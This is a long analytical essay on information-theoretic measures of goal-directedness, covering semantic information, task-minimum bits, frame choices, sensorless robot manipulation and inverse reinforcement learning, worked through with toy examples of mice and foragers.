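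This can reveal a bad description. If a mouse goes straight to the right spot every time, but the best policy in our description would do so only one time in four, we must have left out something the mouse uses. In *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, Bourrat (2023) makes the related point that how coarsely to describe something in biology depends on what we want to predict but isn't arbitrary. Rounding the sizes of bats' wings to the nearest centimetre is harmless for some questions but ruins the answers to others.

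How the observer splits time is harder to deal with. Suppose the cheese stays on one side while a mouse takes ten steps towards it. Each step depends on the cheese's side, so adding up the mutual information step by step gives 10 bits. If we describe the same run as a single dash, we get 1 bit.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert partly avoid this by using transfer entropy, which leaves out whatever a system's own present state already reveals. A mouse that looks once and remembers scores 1 bit, because only the first look counts. A mouse that forgets and looks again at each of k steps can score k bits, though it scores less if its position reveals which side it has been heading for. Both mice take the same path to the same cheese, yet over ten steps the one with the worse memory can score ten times as high.

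We can remove the difference by treating the whole run as one choice. However finely we divide the run, the ten moves together carry 1 bit about the cheese, because the later moves reveal nothing that the first did not. But the two mice behave differently if someone moves the cheese halfway through. The forgetful mouse looks again and follows it, while the other runs to the side that is now empty. The extra bits reflected the forgetful mouse's ability to respond to such a change, which it never needed while the cheese stayed still.

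### Choosing the frame by finding a maximum

The amount of semantic information depends on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we wait before checking its viability, and the probabilities of the starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge all three. For humans, they suggest a timescale between a tenth of a second (the fastest reaction time) and a hundred years. Outside that range, nothing a person knows affects whether they are alive at the end, so the same person would need 0 bits. In their five-cell world, if viability just means being alive, the agent needs 0 bits when we check after four steps, before it can starve, and 1.37 bits when we check after five.

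The observer also chooses the viability function, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped in 2018 that it could be derived from the system's dynamics. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, describes viability as emerging from those dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. But it still offers more than one version, such as keeping entropy low or avoiding a state that resembles death. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) uses a simulated forager's expected lifetime. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that, for an organism, viability could be the change in its stock of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus.

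The choice of what counts as viability can change the result. A cell that already has more phosphorus than it can use needs to know where to find phosphorus in order to collect more, but not in order to live longer. The dynamics determine how long the cell lives and how much phosphorus it gains, but not which of these is the measure of viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a reply to the relativist about the other three choices. They suggest picking the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information. These choices would then depend on the physics rather than on anyone's taste, and a computer could find agents by searching for peaks in the measure. But they leave open which of their measures to maximise.

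We can try this in the five-cell world by varying where the food is likely to be. As before, the agent starts in the middle cell, knows where the food is, and eats if it gets within one cell of the food. The table shows how often the agent would starve if we completely scrambled that knowledge, and how many bits of it the agent needs to survive as well as it does now.

| Where the food may be, with equal chances | Starves if scrambled | Bits needed |
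|---|---|---|
| Middle cell only | 0% | 0 |
| Any of the five cells | 24% | 1.37 |
| Either end or the middle | 44% | 1.58 |
| Either end | 50% | 1 |

The amount of semantic information is highest in the third row, where the agent has to distinguish three equally likely cases. The value of the information depends mainly on how many agents would starve without it, so it peaks at or very near the fourth row. Choosing the frame that maximises the amount gives the agent a grade of 1.58 bits, while choosing the one that maximises the value gives a grade of about 1 bit. The instruction to maximise therefore doesn't determine the grade unless it also specifies which quantity to maximise.

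The result also depends on how widely we search. Suppose we let the agent's starting cell vary too, and put the agent in the same cell as its food, which may be at either end or in the middle. If we then scramble the starting conditions, the agent and the food are in different cells two times out of three. In those cases, the agent stays where it believes the food is and starves. The value of information is now higher than in any row of the table, so a search for the most goal-directed situation leads towards one in which the agent does nothing.

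Searching over boundaries is harder still. Bourrat notes that n variables can be divided into a system and its environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which gives 1,022 divisions for ten variables and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. An observer trying to find the birds in a forest can't check every division, and drawing up a shortlist means choosing the frame again.

Researchers have made smaller searches of this kind. In *The information theory of individuality*, David Krakauer and colleagues use information measures to ask when it is justified to separate a system from its environment. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to groups of species. A group counts as an individual if its present state predicts its future better than any of its parts does and adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse. This method finds a boundary by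 calculation, but it tests how well a group predicts its own future rather than whether it survives, and a group can be predictable without pursuing anything.

Several frames may also tie for the maximum. This is harmless if we want only the maximum value, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose using the starting probabilities that maximise the value of information to calculate their other measures. Their system with 1,001 bits, only one of them useful, has the same value of information as a system that holds the useful bit alone, but the semantic efficiency is 1/1,001 for the first system and 1 for the second.

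This problem is severe in integrated information theory, which grades how conscious a system is with a number, Φ. Calculating Φ takes six nested steps, each of which finds a maximum or minimum. In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) found that in version 3.0 of the theory, ties in the inner steps lead to different final values. For a system of two logic gates, they found 83 values of Φ that fit the definition equally well, including zero. For a model of part of the yeast cell cycle, whose published value was 0.09, they found 244 values between 0 and 0.83 bits.

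Later work on the theory has tried to fix some of these problems. *System Integrated Information* (2022) includes rules for breaking ties. It also states that the search should in principle cover coarser and finer descriptions of the system, but it uses only one for simplicity. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) lists several criteria that could select the right level of detail and leaves the choice between them open. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure involves fewer steps than Φ, so ties may affect it less, but the five-cell world shows that the choice of what to maximise is already a problem for it.

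### Is a frame like a velocity?

A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both speeds are objective, although each depends on a frame of reference. If goal-directedness depends on a frame in the same way, we only have to say which frame we are using.

Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't consider the existing measures fundamentally misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to the chosen variables and time horizons, and compares systems only when these choices match.

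Others think relativists concede too much to the observer. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *DiFrisco and Gawne response* that agency is a real property of living things even though it arises from molecular and evolutionary mechanisms, just as phase transitions are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. The comparison is a good one, because a property can be real even if we have to choose the right description to see it. Nobody can tell that water is boiling from a list of its molecules' positions, but it boils regardless of who is watching.

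*A Matter of Time* locates the goal in the organism itself. An observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, but a living system tends to compensate for disturbances in ways that preserve the conditions it needs to continue. This may be enough to show that a bacterium has a goal whether or not anyone describes it, but we still need a boundary and a timescale to calculate how many bits the goal requires.

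The comparison with velocity makes our measures look better than they are. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a passenger's speed from one frame to the other, and observers on the train and beside the track agree about which of two passengers is overtaking the other. For bits we have only partial rules, such as the proof that irrelevant detail leaves the task minimum unchanged, and even the order of two systems can depend on the frame. Suppose one mouse chooses between eight corridors, which takes 3 bits, and then runs to the end without making another decision. Another runs left or right in five steps, each of which depends on which side the cheese is on. The second mouse scores 5 and ranks above the first if we add up the bits step by step, but it scores 1 and ranks below the first if we treat each run as a whole.

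Using matching frames solves this for two mice in the same maze, provided we also check whether their order changes under other reasonable descriptions. It helps less when the systems are very different. A mouse will die if it goes a week without food, but a crocodile can easily last that long. Over a week, only the mouse needs to know where its food is to survive, but over a few years the crocodile does too. We could give each animal a timescale that suits it, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend, but then the frames would no longer match.

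## Whether the number describes the agent or its task

Two observers who agree on the boundary, the timescale, the list of actions and the goal will calculate the same number of bits. But that number may still describe the task, such as the maze a mouse has to run, rather than the agent performing it.

### Equal success, equal score

The task minimum is taken over all possible policies, so we calculate it only from facts about the task, namely how often each state occurs, which actions are possible and how good each action is in each state. The only fact we use about the actual system is how well it does. Any two systems that do equally well at the same task therefore get the same number, however differently they go about it.

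If the cheese is on the left or right, a mouse that looks for it and always runs to it gets 1 bit, and so does a clockwork mouse that a child always pulls to it on a string. The minimum information required never falls as the success rate rises, so ranking systems on one task by their bits ranks them by success, with a tie at zero for everything that does no better than the best blind policy. We could rank them by success without information theory, so the bits add something only when we compare different tasks. The same mouse can get 3 bits for always finding the cheese among eight spots and 1 bit for always finding it on the left or right.

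None of this is a problem for the researchers who invented the measure, because they wanted a limit that holds for every agent. Van Dijk and Polani point out that an agent can't reach the desired performance if its sensors are too coarse, or its brain too slow, to take in the minimum. Salge and Polani add that mutual information is symmetric, so a successful agent's actions must reveal at least that much about the world. Both facts hold for the clockwork mouse, whose path shows where the cheese is even though it was the child who looked. We can infer from the minimum that something took in at least 1 bit, but not whether it was the agent.

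Robotics has a similar result about a machine's internal workings. *A mathematical characterization of minimally sufficient robot brains* proves, in a general setting, that a smallest sufficient internal system exists for given hardware and a given task, and that it is unique under some general conditions. This minimum also depends on the task and the hardware, not on whether the robot's actual program came from learning, planning or human insight.

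Semantic information seems to avoid the objection, since we calculate it by scrambling the information one particular system has. We can check this with the five-cell food-seeker because it is so simple.

### Changing nothing but the reach

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's published model, the agent can eat from up to one cell away. We can change this reach to 0 or 2 and leave everything else the same, including the 2.32 bits that the agent starts with. None of the three agents ever starves, and they all take exactly the same steps because they never change their belief about where the food is and keep walking there even after they have eaten.

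With a reach of 0, the agent has to stand in the same cell as its food. If the food is in cell 1 and we make the agent believe it is in cell 2, the agent stops one cell short and dies. Whichever two cells we merge, at least one of the possible mix-ups is fatal. A death adds 100 bits of entropy, far more than any other change in the model could save, so the agent needs all 2.32 bits.

A reach of 1 gives the published result of 1.37 bits, because food in the middle three cells is within reach from the start. With a reach of 2, the agent can reach food in any cell without moving. Scrambling all its information would not reduce its survival, so it needs 0 bits.

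For the task minimum, suppose the agent makes a single choice, left or right, and walks to that end of the row. With a reach of 0, it must go left for food in cells 1 and 2 and right for food in cells 4 and 5. If the food is in the middle cell, it eats before it moves, so it can toss a coin. The choice then has an entropy of 1 bit, of which the coin accounts for one-fifth of a bit on average:

I(S;A) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 bits

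With a reach of 1, only cells 1 and 5 require a particular direction. The agent can toss a coin in the other three of the five cells, so the minimum is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4 bits. With a reach of 2, the minimum is zero.

| Reach | Bits held | Bits needed | Task minimum | Starves if fully scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 1 cell | 2.32 | 1.37 | 0.4 | 24% |
| 2 cells | 2.32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

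So an agent with the same knowledge, taking the same steps, can score anything from 0 to 2.32 bits depending on the length of its arm. Polani found something similar on the 11-by-11 grid, where the task minimum rose when the same four actions had different effects in different cells.

A defender of semantic information could reply that the long-armed agent should score zero, because its walking does nothing for its survival and so it isn't walking in order to survive. That is a fair point, but the score can change without any change in the agent. If we put the same agent in the middle of a row of seven cells, it can no longer reach the two ends, and it needs 1.15 bits. It was equally ready to walk to its food in the shorter row, but it didn't need to.

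The gap between the third and fourth columns shows that semantic information depends on how an agent works. A second agent with a reach of 1 knows only a direction. It walks to the left end for food in cell 1 or 2, to the right end for food in cell 4 or 5, and tosses a coin for food in the middle. Like the original, it always eats, but it needs only 0.4 bits. The original needs 1.37 bits because it stops at the exact cell its information indicates, so more kinds of mistake would kill it. Semantic information therefore distinguishes two agents that the task minimum can't, but it gives a higher score to the agent that copes worse with bad information. It is hard to see why that agent is more goal-directed.

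Even the task minimum of 0.4 depends on the agent making only one choice. If it can turn round, an agent with a reach of 1 needs no information, because it can follow a fixed search plan. It steps left once, then goes right, and within three moves it has come close enough to every cell to eat any food there.

### A forager with a failing sensor

Reach might matter less in a world that is bigger and less tidy than a row of five cells. In *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents*, Damian Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager in a large square where food keeps appearing and decaying at random places. The forager burns fuel at a steady rate and dies when it runs out. It travels in a straight line until it senses food within a distance R, then turns towards the food and keeps going until it comes within a shorter distance, r, of something it can collect.

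The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. With noise η, the direction it turns is off from the food's by a random angle of up to 180η degrees on either side, so each sighting gives it log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. If the error can be up to 45 degrees either way, for example, η is 1/4 and the forager gets 2 bits. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability as average lifetime.

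Small amounts of noise hardly shortened the foragers' lives. On a graph of lifetime against information, this appears as a long plateau. Below a certain number of bits, lifetimes fell steeply. Simple geometry explains where the fall begins. A forager heading slightly off course still collects its food if its path passes within r of it. The hardest case is food at the very edge of sensor range, which the forager can miss once

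sin(πη) > r/R

so the threshold is log₂[π / arcsin(r/R)] bits per sighting. The foragers in the main simulations could sense four times as far as they could collect. They could therefore be up to 14.5 degrees off course without missing anything, which puts the threshold at about 3.64 bits.

The formula depends only on the collecting distance and the sensing distance. Doubling the collecting distance lowers the threshold to 2.58 bits, while doubling the sensing distance raises it to 4.65 bits, so a forager that senses farther but reaches no farther needs more information from each sighting. Speed greatly affects how long a forager lives but not its threshold. At the slowest speed tested, a forager that starts with half a tank and a useless sensor lives for about 0.56 times as long as a full tank lasts, compared with 1.25 times at the fastest.

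Sowinski and colleagues also varied how the forager searched when no food was in sight. One version wandered at random, and another alternated between looking for food and travelling without looking. A third mixed slow stretches with occasional very fast ones, as some animals seem to do. The straight-line forager lived longest and the one with variable speed had the shortest life, but the threshold was the same for all four.

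This seems to be fairly strong evidence that the number describes the body and the task. But the noise affected only the moment of sighting, and all the foragers behave alike from then until they eat. They differ in how they search beforehand, so a fuller test would also scramble whatever guides the search.

Another difficulty is that the plateau slopes very slightly, because a forager that sets off at the wrong angle has to walk a little further. With the settings above, the researchers' formula implies that noise on the plateau shortens a forager's lifetime by at most about 4%, and by about half a percent at 5 bits per sighting. But the exact definition of semantic information allows no loss at all, so the forager would need a perfect sense of direction, which takes infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues get a finite answer by reporting where the curve bends. This is sensible, but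 it requires deciding how small a loss to ignore.

### The same score with different wiring

The food-seekers had different bodies, but we can also compare agents that have the same kind of body, face the same task and do equally well. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which small artificial creatures evolved in a world of falling blocks. To score, a creature had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It could have up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each either on or off. The creatures began with no connections and gained them through mutation and selection.

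Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations. Thirteen ended with creatures that never made a mistake. Six of those had feedback connections, which let activity return to an element that had helped cause it. In some of the others, signals ran only from the sensors to the motors. All thirteen get the same score on any measure that uses only success, including the task minimum.

Albantakis concludes that to find out whether a system's goals mean anything to the system itself, we should ask what the system is rather than what it does. Two elements that affect each other form a unit with its own boundary, while a one-way network is only a series of switches that an observer chooses to group together. This conclusion rests on integrated information theory, in which a one-way network has a Φ of zero by definition. Someone who rejects the theory can accept every result of the experiment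 and still deny that feedback has anything to do with goals. Albantakis also uses version 3.0 of the theory, in which Hanson and Walker found many conflicting Φ values for the same system. Albantakis doesn't claim that the creatures with feedback have goals, only that they meet one condition for having them.

Whether or not the theory is right, differently wired systems can agree on every trial in one test and disagree in another, and no calculation based on their success in the first test could reveal this. The evolution experiments give some reason to think the wiring matters, because the creatures evolved more feedback in a harder version, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5.

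Counting the bits inside a creature doesn't show whether the number describes the agent or its task either. As with the maps that probes found inside a language model, an observer may be able to read information from a system that the system never uses. One measure counts the information that a creature's internal elements carry about the blocks beyond what its sensors carry at that moment. A camera scores zero on this measure, though it can copy more than ten million bits of its surroundings. Larger creatures in a similar task reached only about 0.6 bits.

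### Tilting a tray without looking

The clockwork mouse got 1 bit for work that somebody else did. Conversely, a machine can reach a difficult goal on purpose and get zero. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) dropped a flat object into a tray at a random angle and had a robot arm tilt the tray. When the tray tilts, the object slides into a wall, along it or into a corner, and two different starting positions sometimes lead to the same final position. For some objects, a suitable series of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. They wrote a planner that finds such a series from a simple model of sliding, and report that "sometimes the programs work".

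The robot has no sensors and makes the same tilts wherever the object starts, so its actions carry 0 bits about the object's position. Yet it brings about a particular outcome from many starting points, and somebody planned every move. In a simpler example from LaValle's *Gaining Information Without Sensors* (2020), six tilts roll a ball to a chosen corner of a tray with barriers, wherever the ball starts. Goldberg also proved in *Orienting polygonal parts without sensors* that, for any flat polygonal part, some series of gripper actions will orient it, apart from ambiguities due to symmetry.

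The robot doesn't need some of the information that success normally takes. It doesn't have to find out where the object is, because the walls push the object to the same place wherever it starts. The uncertainty about the object's starting position leaves as heat through friction and collisions, as it does when the agent forces a switch to 1 without reading it. Erdmann and Mason describe this as "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries".

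The rest of the information is in the design and the plan. Donald, Jennings and Rus (1997), in *Information Invariants for Distributed Manipulation*, note that an industrial robot's surroundings and control program contain a lot of information that nobody has stated explicitly. Carrying out a plan that relies on the mechanics may take almost no computation, although working out the plan can take a lot. They therefore list what the mechanics of a task provide as a resource, alongside sensors, memory, communication, computation and the robot's changes to its surroundings. In their experiments, two robots pushed a couch in a straight line without exchanging messages, because each could feel the other's pushes through the couch. Donald and colleagues wanted a way to convert between these resources, but said they were far from a complete theory.

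In *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) simulated an L-shaped wrench in a tray that could tilt in eight directions. The planned sequence took five tilts. There are 8⁵ sequences of that length, so choosing one takes at most 15 bits. They also tested 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 starting positions. Of these, 29 brought the wrench to a single final position, at the resolution of their grid. If two-thirds of random sequences work, selecting one that does takes about 0.6 bits. The fastest successful random sequence needed eight tilts.

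So a long sequence of random tilts can replace most of the information in the plan, if the wrench's final position doesn't matter. The random tilts reduce the possible outcomes to one, but nobody chose that outcome, which is a good reason to deny that the tilting pursues anything.

The blind method also fails easily when conditions change. Mannam and colleagues took their best random sequence and varied the friction across the floor of the tray. The sequence still worked on 10 of 13 floors with slight variations, but on none of the seven with larger ones. With a real robot and a real wrench, the uncertainty fell over 50 tilts but didn't reach zero. A robot with a camera could notice that the wrench had stuck and tilt again. The two robots would succeed equally often on a smooth floor, and their success rates would differ only on rougher floors.

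The task minimum is zero for the tilting whether a planner or a random number generator chose the sequence. Including the planner in the system would help only if the planner had something variable to respond to. With one wrench and one tray, the planner produces the same plan every time, so the plan carries no information about anything.

### Four repairs

The obvious response is to measure the information that the system itself uses, since I(S;A) for the actual policy describes what the system does. This gives all three food-seekers 2.32 bits, which seems right for agents that take identical steps. But waste, such as the mouse's squeaks at the lamp, still raises the score, and the robot with the tray still gets zero.

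Dividing the task minimum by the information a system uses gives the fraction of that information it needed. The table includes two mice that succeed 80% of the time. One is the lopsided mouse, which errs only when the cheese is on the right.

| Mouse | Success rate | Bits used | Task minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the cheese | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gets it, and squeaks at the lamp | 100% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
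| Errs equally on both sides | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Errs only on the right | 80% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The ratio describes the agent, since it distinguishes between equally successful mice. It measures how efficiently the agent uses information. A mouse that misses one piece of cheese in five gets full marks, while a mouse that never misses gets half marks because it squeaks. For a blind mouse, the ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

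Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic efficiency is another ratio of this kind. It has the same weakness and also depends on reach. It is 1, 0.59 and 0 for the three food-seekers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that walks away from its food. That agent's efficiency is also 0.59, even though its knowledge lowers its viability by 13.7 bits.

We could keep the whole curve, since any single number discards most of what the calculations produce. For the task minimum, we could draw the trade-off curve and mark where the actual system lies. The system's height on the plot would show how well it does, and its distance from the curve would show how much information it wastes. For semantic information, we could keep the information/viability curve. With a reach of 2, this curve is flat. With a reach of 1, it is flat down to 1.37 bits and then drops. With a reach of 0, it drops as soon as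 information is reduced, and at 1.37 bits the agent already starves at least one time in five.

This is the most transparent of the repairs, because it shows the trade-offs and keeps the choice of success rate visible. The forager's curve also shows how abruptly its need for information begins, which the threshold alone doesn't. But curves don't always rank systems. If one system does better with little information and another with plenty, their curves cross, and someone has to decide which part matters more. The curves also still change with reach, so they describe a system in its surroundings and not the system alone.

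**Averaging over many environments.** Suppose a cage has ten coloured lights and two levers. When a light comes on, only one lever delivers food, and the cage's wiring determines which lever is correct for each light. A mouse's inborn habits might happen to match the wiring perfectly, so that in this cage it behaves just like a mouse that learned which levers to press. If we rewire the cage at random, only the second mouse will adjust.

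We can therefore measure the mutual information between the wiring and the policy a mouse settles on. There are 2¹⁰ equally likely wirings. The mouse with fixed habits gets 0 bits, however well it did in the first cage, and a mouse that learns every wiring perfectly gets 10. One that learns six lights and always presses the left lever for the other four gets 6.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a general formula for the perfect learner. If an agent can be in n states with m actions in each, and each possible policy is the single best one in an equal share of environments, then the best policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For ten lights and two levers, this is 10 log₂ 2, or 10 bits.

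The formula also shows the limit of the repair. It depends on the number of states and actions but not on the agent, so all perfect learners get the same score. The score doesn't depend on what the goal is either, provided the conditions hold. For systems that always succeed, the old objection still applies, except that the score now describes a set of environments instead of a single task. The repair helps with systems that succeed in some environments and fail in others, which probably include every real animal and machine.

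Averaging over environments would also improve the earlier tests. Across rows of different lengths, the long-armed food-seeker would sometimes need to know where its food is. A tray-tilting planner that receives a new object each time would have to respond to the object's shape, though perhaps only a little, since Mannam and colleagues found that one random sequence worked for 10 of 15 triangular objects. But both averages depend on which environments we include and how often each occurs. If most of the rows are short, for example, the long-armed agent's average stays close to zero.

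## Which goal the system is credited with

All the scores so far depend on a goal that somebody chose, such as reaching the cheese, reaching the centre of the grid or staying alive. If we credit a system with a different goal, the task minimum can change even though the system, its surroundings and its behaviour stay the same. For a system whose policy involves no randomness, our choice of goal can make the task minimum as low as zero or as high as all the information the system uses.

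### From nothing to everything

Let f(s) be the action that a system takes in state s, and suppose we credit it with the goal of doing exactly what it does. The utility function is then

U(s,a) = 1 if a = f(s), and 0 otherwise

The system gets the full utility of 1 in every state. Any policy that does as well must also take the action f(s) in every state that occurs, so it is the same policy. Because the minimum is taken over only this policy, the task minimum equals the information the system uses, which is the entropy of its actions, H(A).

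Suppose we credit the system with a goal that anything satisfies, so that U(s,a) is 0 for every state and action. All policies then do equally well, including a blind one that always takes the same action, so the task minimum is zero.

Whatever goal we credit the system with, the minimum information that goal requires lies between zero and the amount the system uses, as long as we require only the success the system actually achieves. Mutual information is never negative, and the minimum can't exceed what the system uses because the system's own policy is always among the policies we compare.

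Many goals give numbers in between. The mouse that always runs to the correct one of eight spots uses 3 bits. We could say that it cares about the cheese only when the cheese is at one of the first k spots, and otherwise doesn't mind where it goes. The mouse also achieves this goal perfectly. A mouse that achieved it with as little information as possible would pick one of those k spots at random whenever the cheese was elsewhere, so the task minimum is (k/8) log₂ k bits.

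| Spots where the cheese matters | Task minimum (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 3 |

These goals are contrived, but more natural ones raise the same problem. The mouse fully achieves both "reach the cheese" and "reach the side the cheese is on", but the first requires 3 bits and the second requires 1.

We therefore can't use the number of bits a goal requires to choose which goal to credit a system with. If we always picked the goal that required the most bits, we could pick "do exactly what this system does" every time, because no other goal would require more. A mouse's squeaks at a lamp would then count as part of its goal, and a rock on a ridge would get 1 bit for rolling whichever way it rolls. If we always picked the goal that required the fewest bits, every system would get zero.

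Goals that a system can't influence also score zero. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that a purely behavioural definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. Its example is a stone that can't move in any direction, for which random and optimal behaviour are the same. This objection matters less for the task minimum, because a goal the stone can't influence adds nothing to its score.

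### What behaviour leaves open

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a system's goals from its behaviour. Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Abel and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere fits every system, because all behaviour then earns the same reward.

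Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward function that sets the observed policy furthest apart from worse ones. This rules out the zero reward, under which every policy scores the same. But if the reward can depend on the action itself, the rule favours a reward for doing exactly what the system does, because that penalises every departure from the policy. They also added a penalty for complicated rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this encourages rewards that are zero in all but a few states.

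These methods assume that the system pursues its goal well, but real systems make mistakes. Suppose the mouse, which has eight spots to choose from, goes to spot 7 when the cheese is at spot 8, and otherwise always finds the cheese. If it wants the cheese and this is an error, it succeeds seven times in eight, which requires at least 2.11 bits. If it is doing what it wants, perhaps because it dislikes spot 8, it never fails, which requires at least 2.75 bits.

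Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the system's biases. Even someone who knows the policy perfectly can't separate the reward from the planner, because any reward can produce any policy with a suitable planner.

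We might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that some strange explanations are always among the simplest:

- The system wants nothing and follows its policy regardless.
- The system wants to do exactly what it does, and always succeeds.
- The system wants to avoid doing what it does, and always picks the option it likes least.

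The first two have the same goals as the two ends of our range. They are simple because every explanation must be able to generate the policy. If someone finds a short program that combines a sensible goal with a sensible planner, we can use it to generate the policy and add a few lines declaring that the policy is a reflex or a goal in itself. The strange explanation is therefore longer by at most a small fixed amount. We can also reverse both the goal and the planner of any explanation without making it much more complex. For example, "the mouse hates cheese and always makes the worst choice" is about as simple as "the mouse loves cheese and always makes the best one".

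The argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. They also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are considerably longer than the strange ones. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is less plausible for a mouse, whose biases may be few and easy to describe. But even for the mouse, simplicity gives us little or no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

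People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. With a strong enough assumption, observation can reveal much more about a system's goal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that a system's choices are random in a particular way, much as MEG does. They prove that we can then recover its reward, up to an added constant, by watching it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Rearranging the maze can therefore help us identify the mouse's goal, but only if we already have an assumption about how the mouse makes mistakes.

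### Is survival a goal that nobody has to supply?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert would reply that a self-maintaining system has the goal of survival whether or not anyone credits it with one. The scientist still chooses the viability function, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider that choice less arbitrary than choosing a utility function, because a viability function has to apply to everything from a rock to a galaxy, whereas most utility functions suit only one scenario. They also regard survival as a minimal part of nearly every goal, since a system almost always has to exist to achieve anything else.

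Choosing survival as the goal avoids both ends of the range, since not everything satisfies it and a mouse gets no credit for squeaking at a lamp. But it assigns every system the same goal in advance, so we still need to find out whether a particular system pursues it. We can't tell this from the amount of semantic information, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-avoiding agent shows.

Like the food-seeker, this agent starts in the middle of a five-cell row and knows where the food is. It walks away from the food until it reaches the end of the row. If the food is in one of the middle three cells, the agent eats before it leaves. If the food is at either end, which happens two times in five, the agent goes to the opposite end and starves. When we scramble its knowledge, it sometimes walks to the food by mistake, so it starves only about half as often.

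| | Food-seeker | Food-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Bits held | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Bits needed | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Value of the information (bits) | 22.1 | −13.7 |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The two agents need the same number of bits because the same differences in the food's location matter to both. The amount of semantic information includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. Only the sign of the information's value distinguishes the agent whose knowledge keeps it alive from the one whose knowledge kills it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as a strength, since a theory of meaning should allow for a system that is wrong about the world.

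We could also change the definition to count only helpful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the least information that leaves viability *the same*. If we looked for the least that leaves viability *at least as good*, the food-seeker would still need 1.37 bits, but the food-avoider would need none, because it lives longer without any information.

Neither the sign nor the new definition helps identify the goal of a system that destroys itself in pursuit of something else. Suppose a homing torpedo knows whether a ship is on its left or right, and survives only if it misses. It never survives with this information, but would survive half the time without it. Judged by survival, the torpedo holds 1 bit of harmful information, like a food-avoiding agent in a world with two cells of food. If we check on the torpedo before it could have reached the ship, it needs no information to survive.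 The measure therefore doesn't show, at any timescale, that the torpedo is pursuing the ship.

Living things sacrifice themselves too. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. If we treat the bee's whole colony as the system, what the bee knows about an intruder helps the system survive. For the salmon, we could include its offspring in the system and check viability later. Both descriptions are sensible, but we choose them because we already think the bee is defending its colony and the salmon is reproducing.

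A defender of semantic information could say that the torpedo has no goal of its own, only its designers' goal. This fits Kolchinsky and Wolpert's aim of finding goals that belong to the system itself. But then their measure grades only directedness towards survival, and we need another measure for any other goal.

### When the goal changes

Most animals pursue different goals at different times. Suppose a mouse is hungry half the time and thirsty the other half. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, with water on the other side, and the mouse always goes to the one it wants. An observer who doesn't know which one it wants will find that it goes left half the time, wherever the cheese is. The mutual information between the cheese's side and the mouse's move is zero, so the mouse seems to have a blind policy. An observer who knows when the mouse is hungry will find that it uses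 1 bit of information about the cheese's side.

van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, add the current goal to the calculation as a random quantity, G. They define relevant goal information as the smallest value of

I(G;A|S)

among all policies that reach a given level of success. This is the information that the action carries about the current goal for someone who already knows the state. The mouse needs 1 bit at the point where it turns left or right, because it has to take account of whether it is hungry or thirsty. In a corridor leading up to that point it would need none, since it would walk forward either way.

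The main example is a grid with six rooms connected by doorways. Each free cell in the rooms is equally likely to be the goal, and the reward for reaching it shrinks by a tenth with each step. An agent could get close to 90% of the best possible performance with about half the goal information that optimal performance required.

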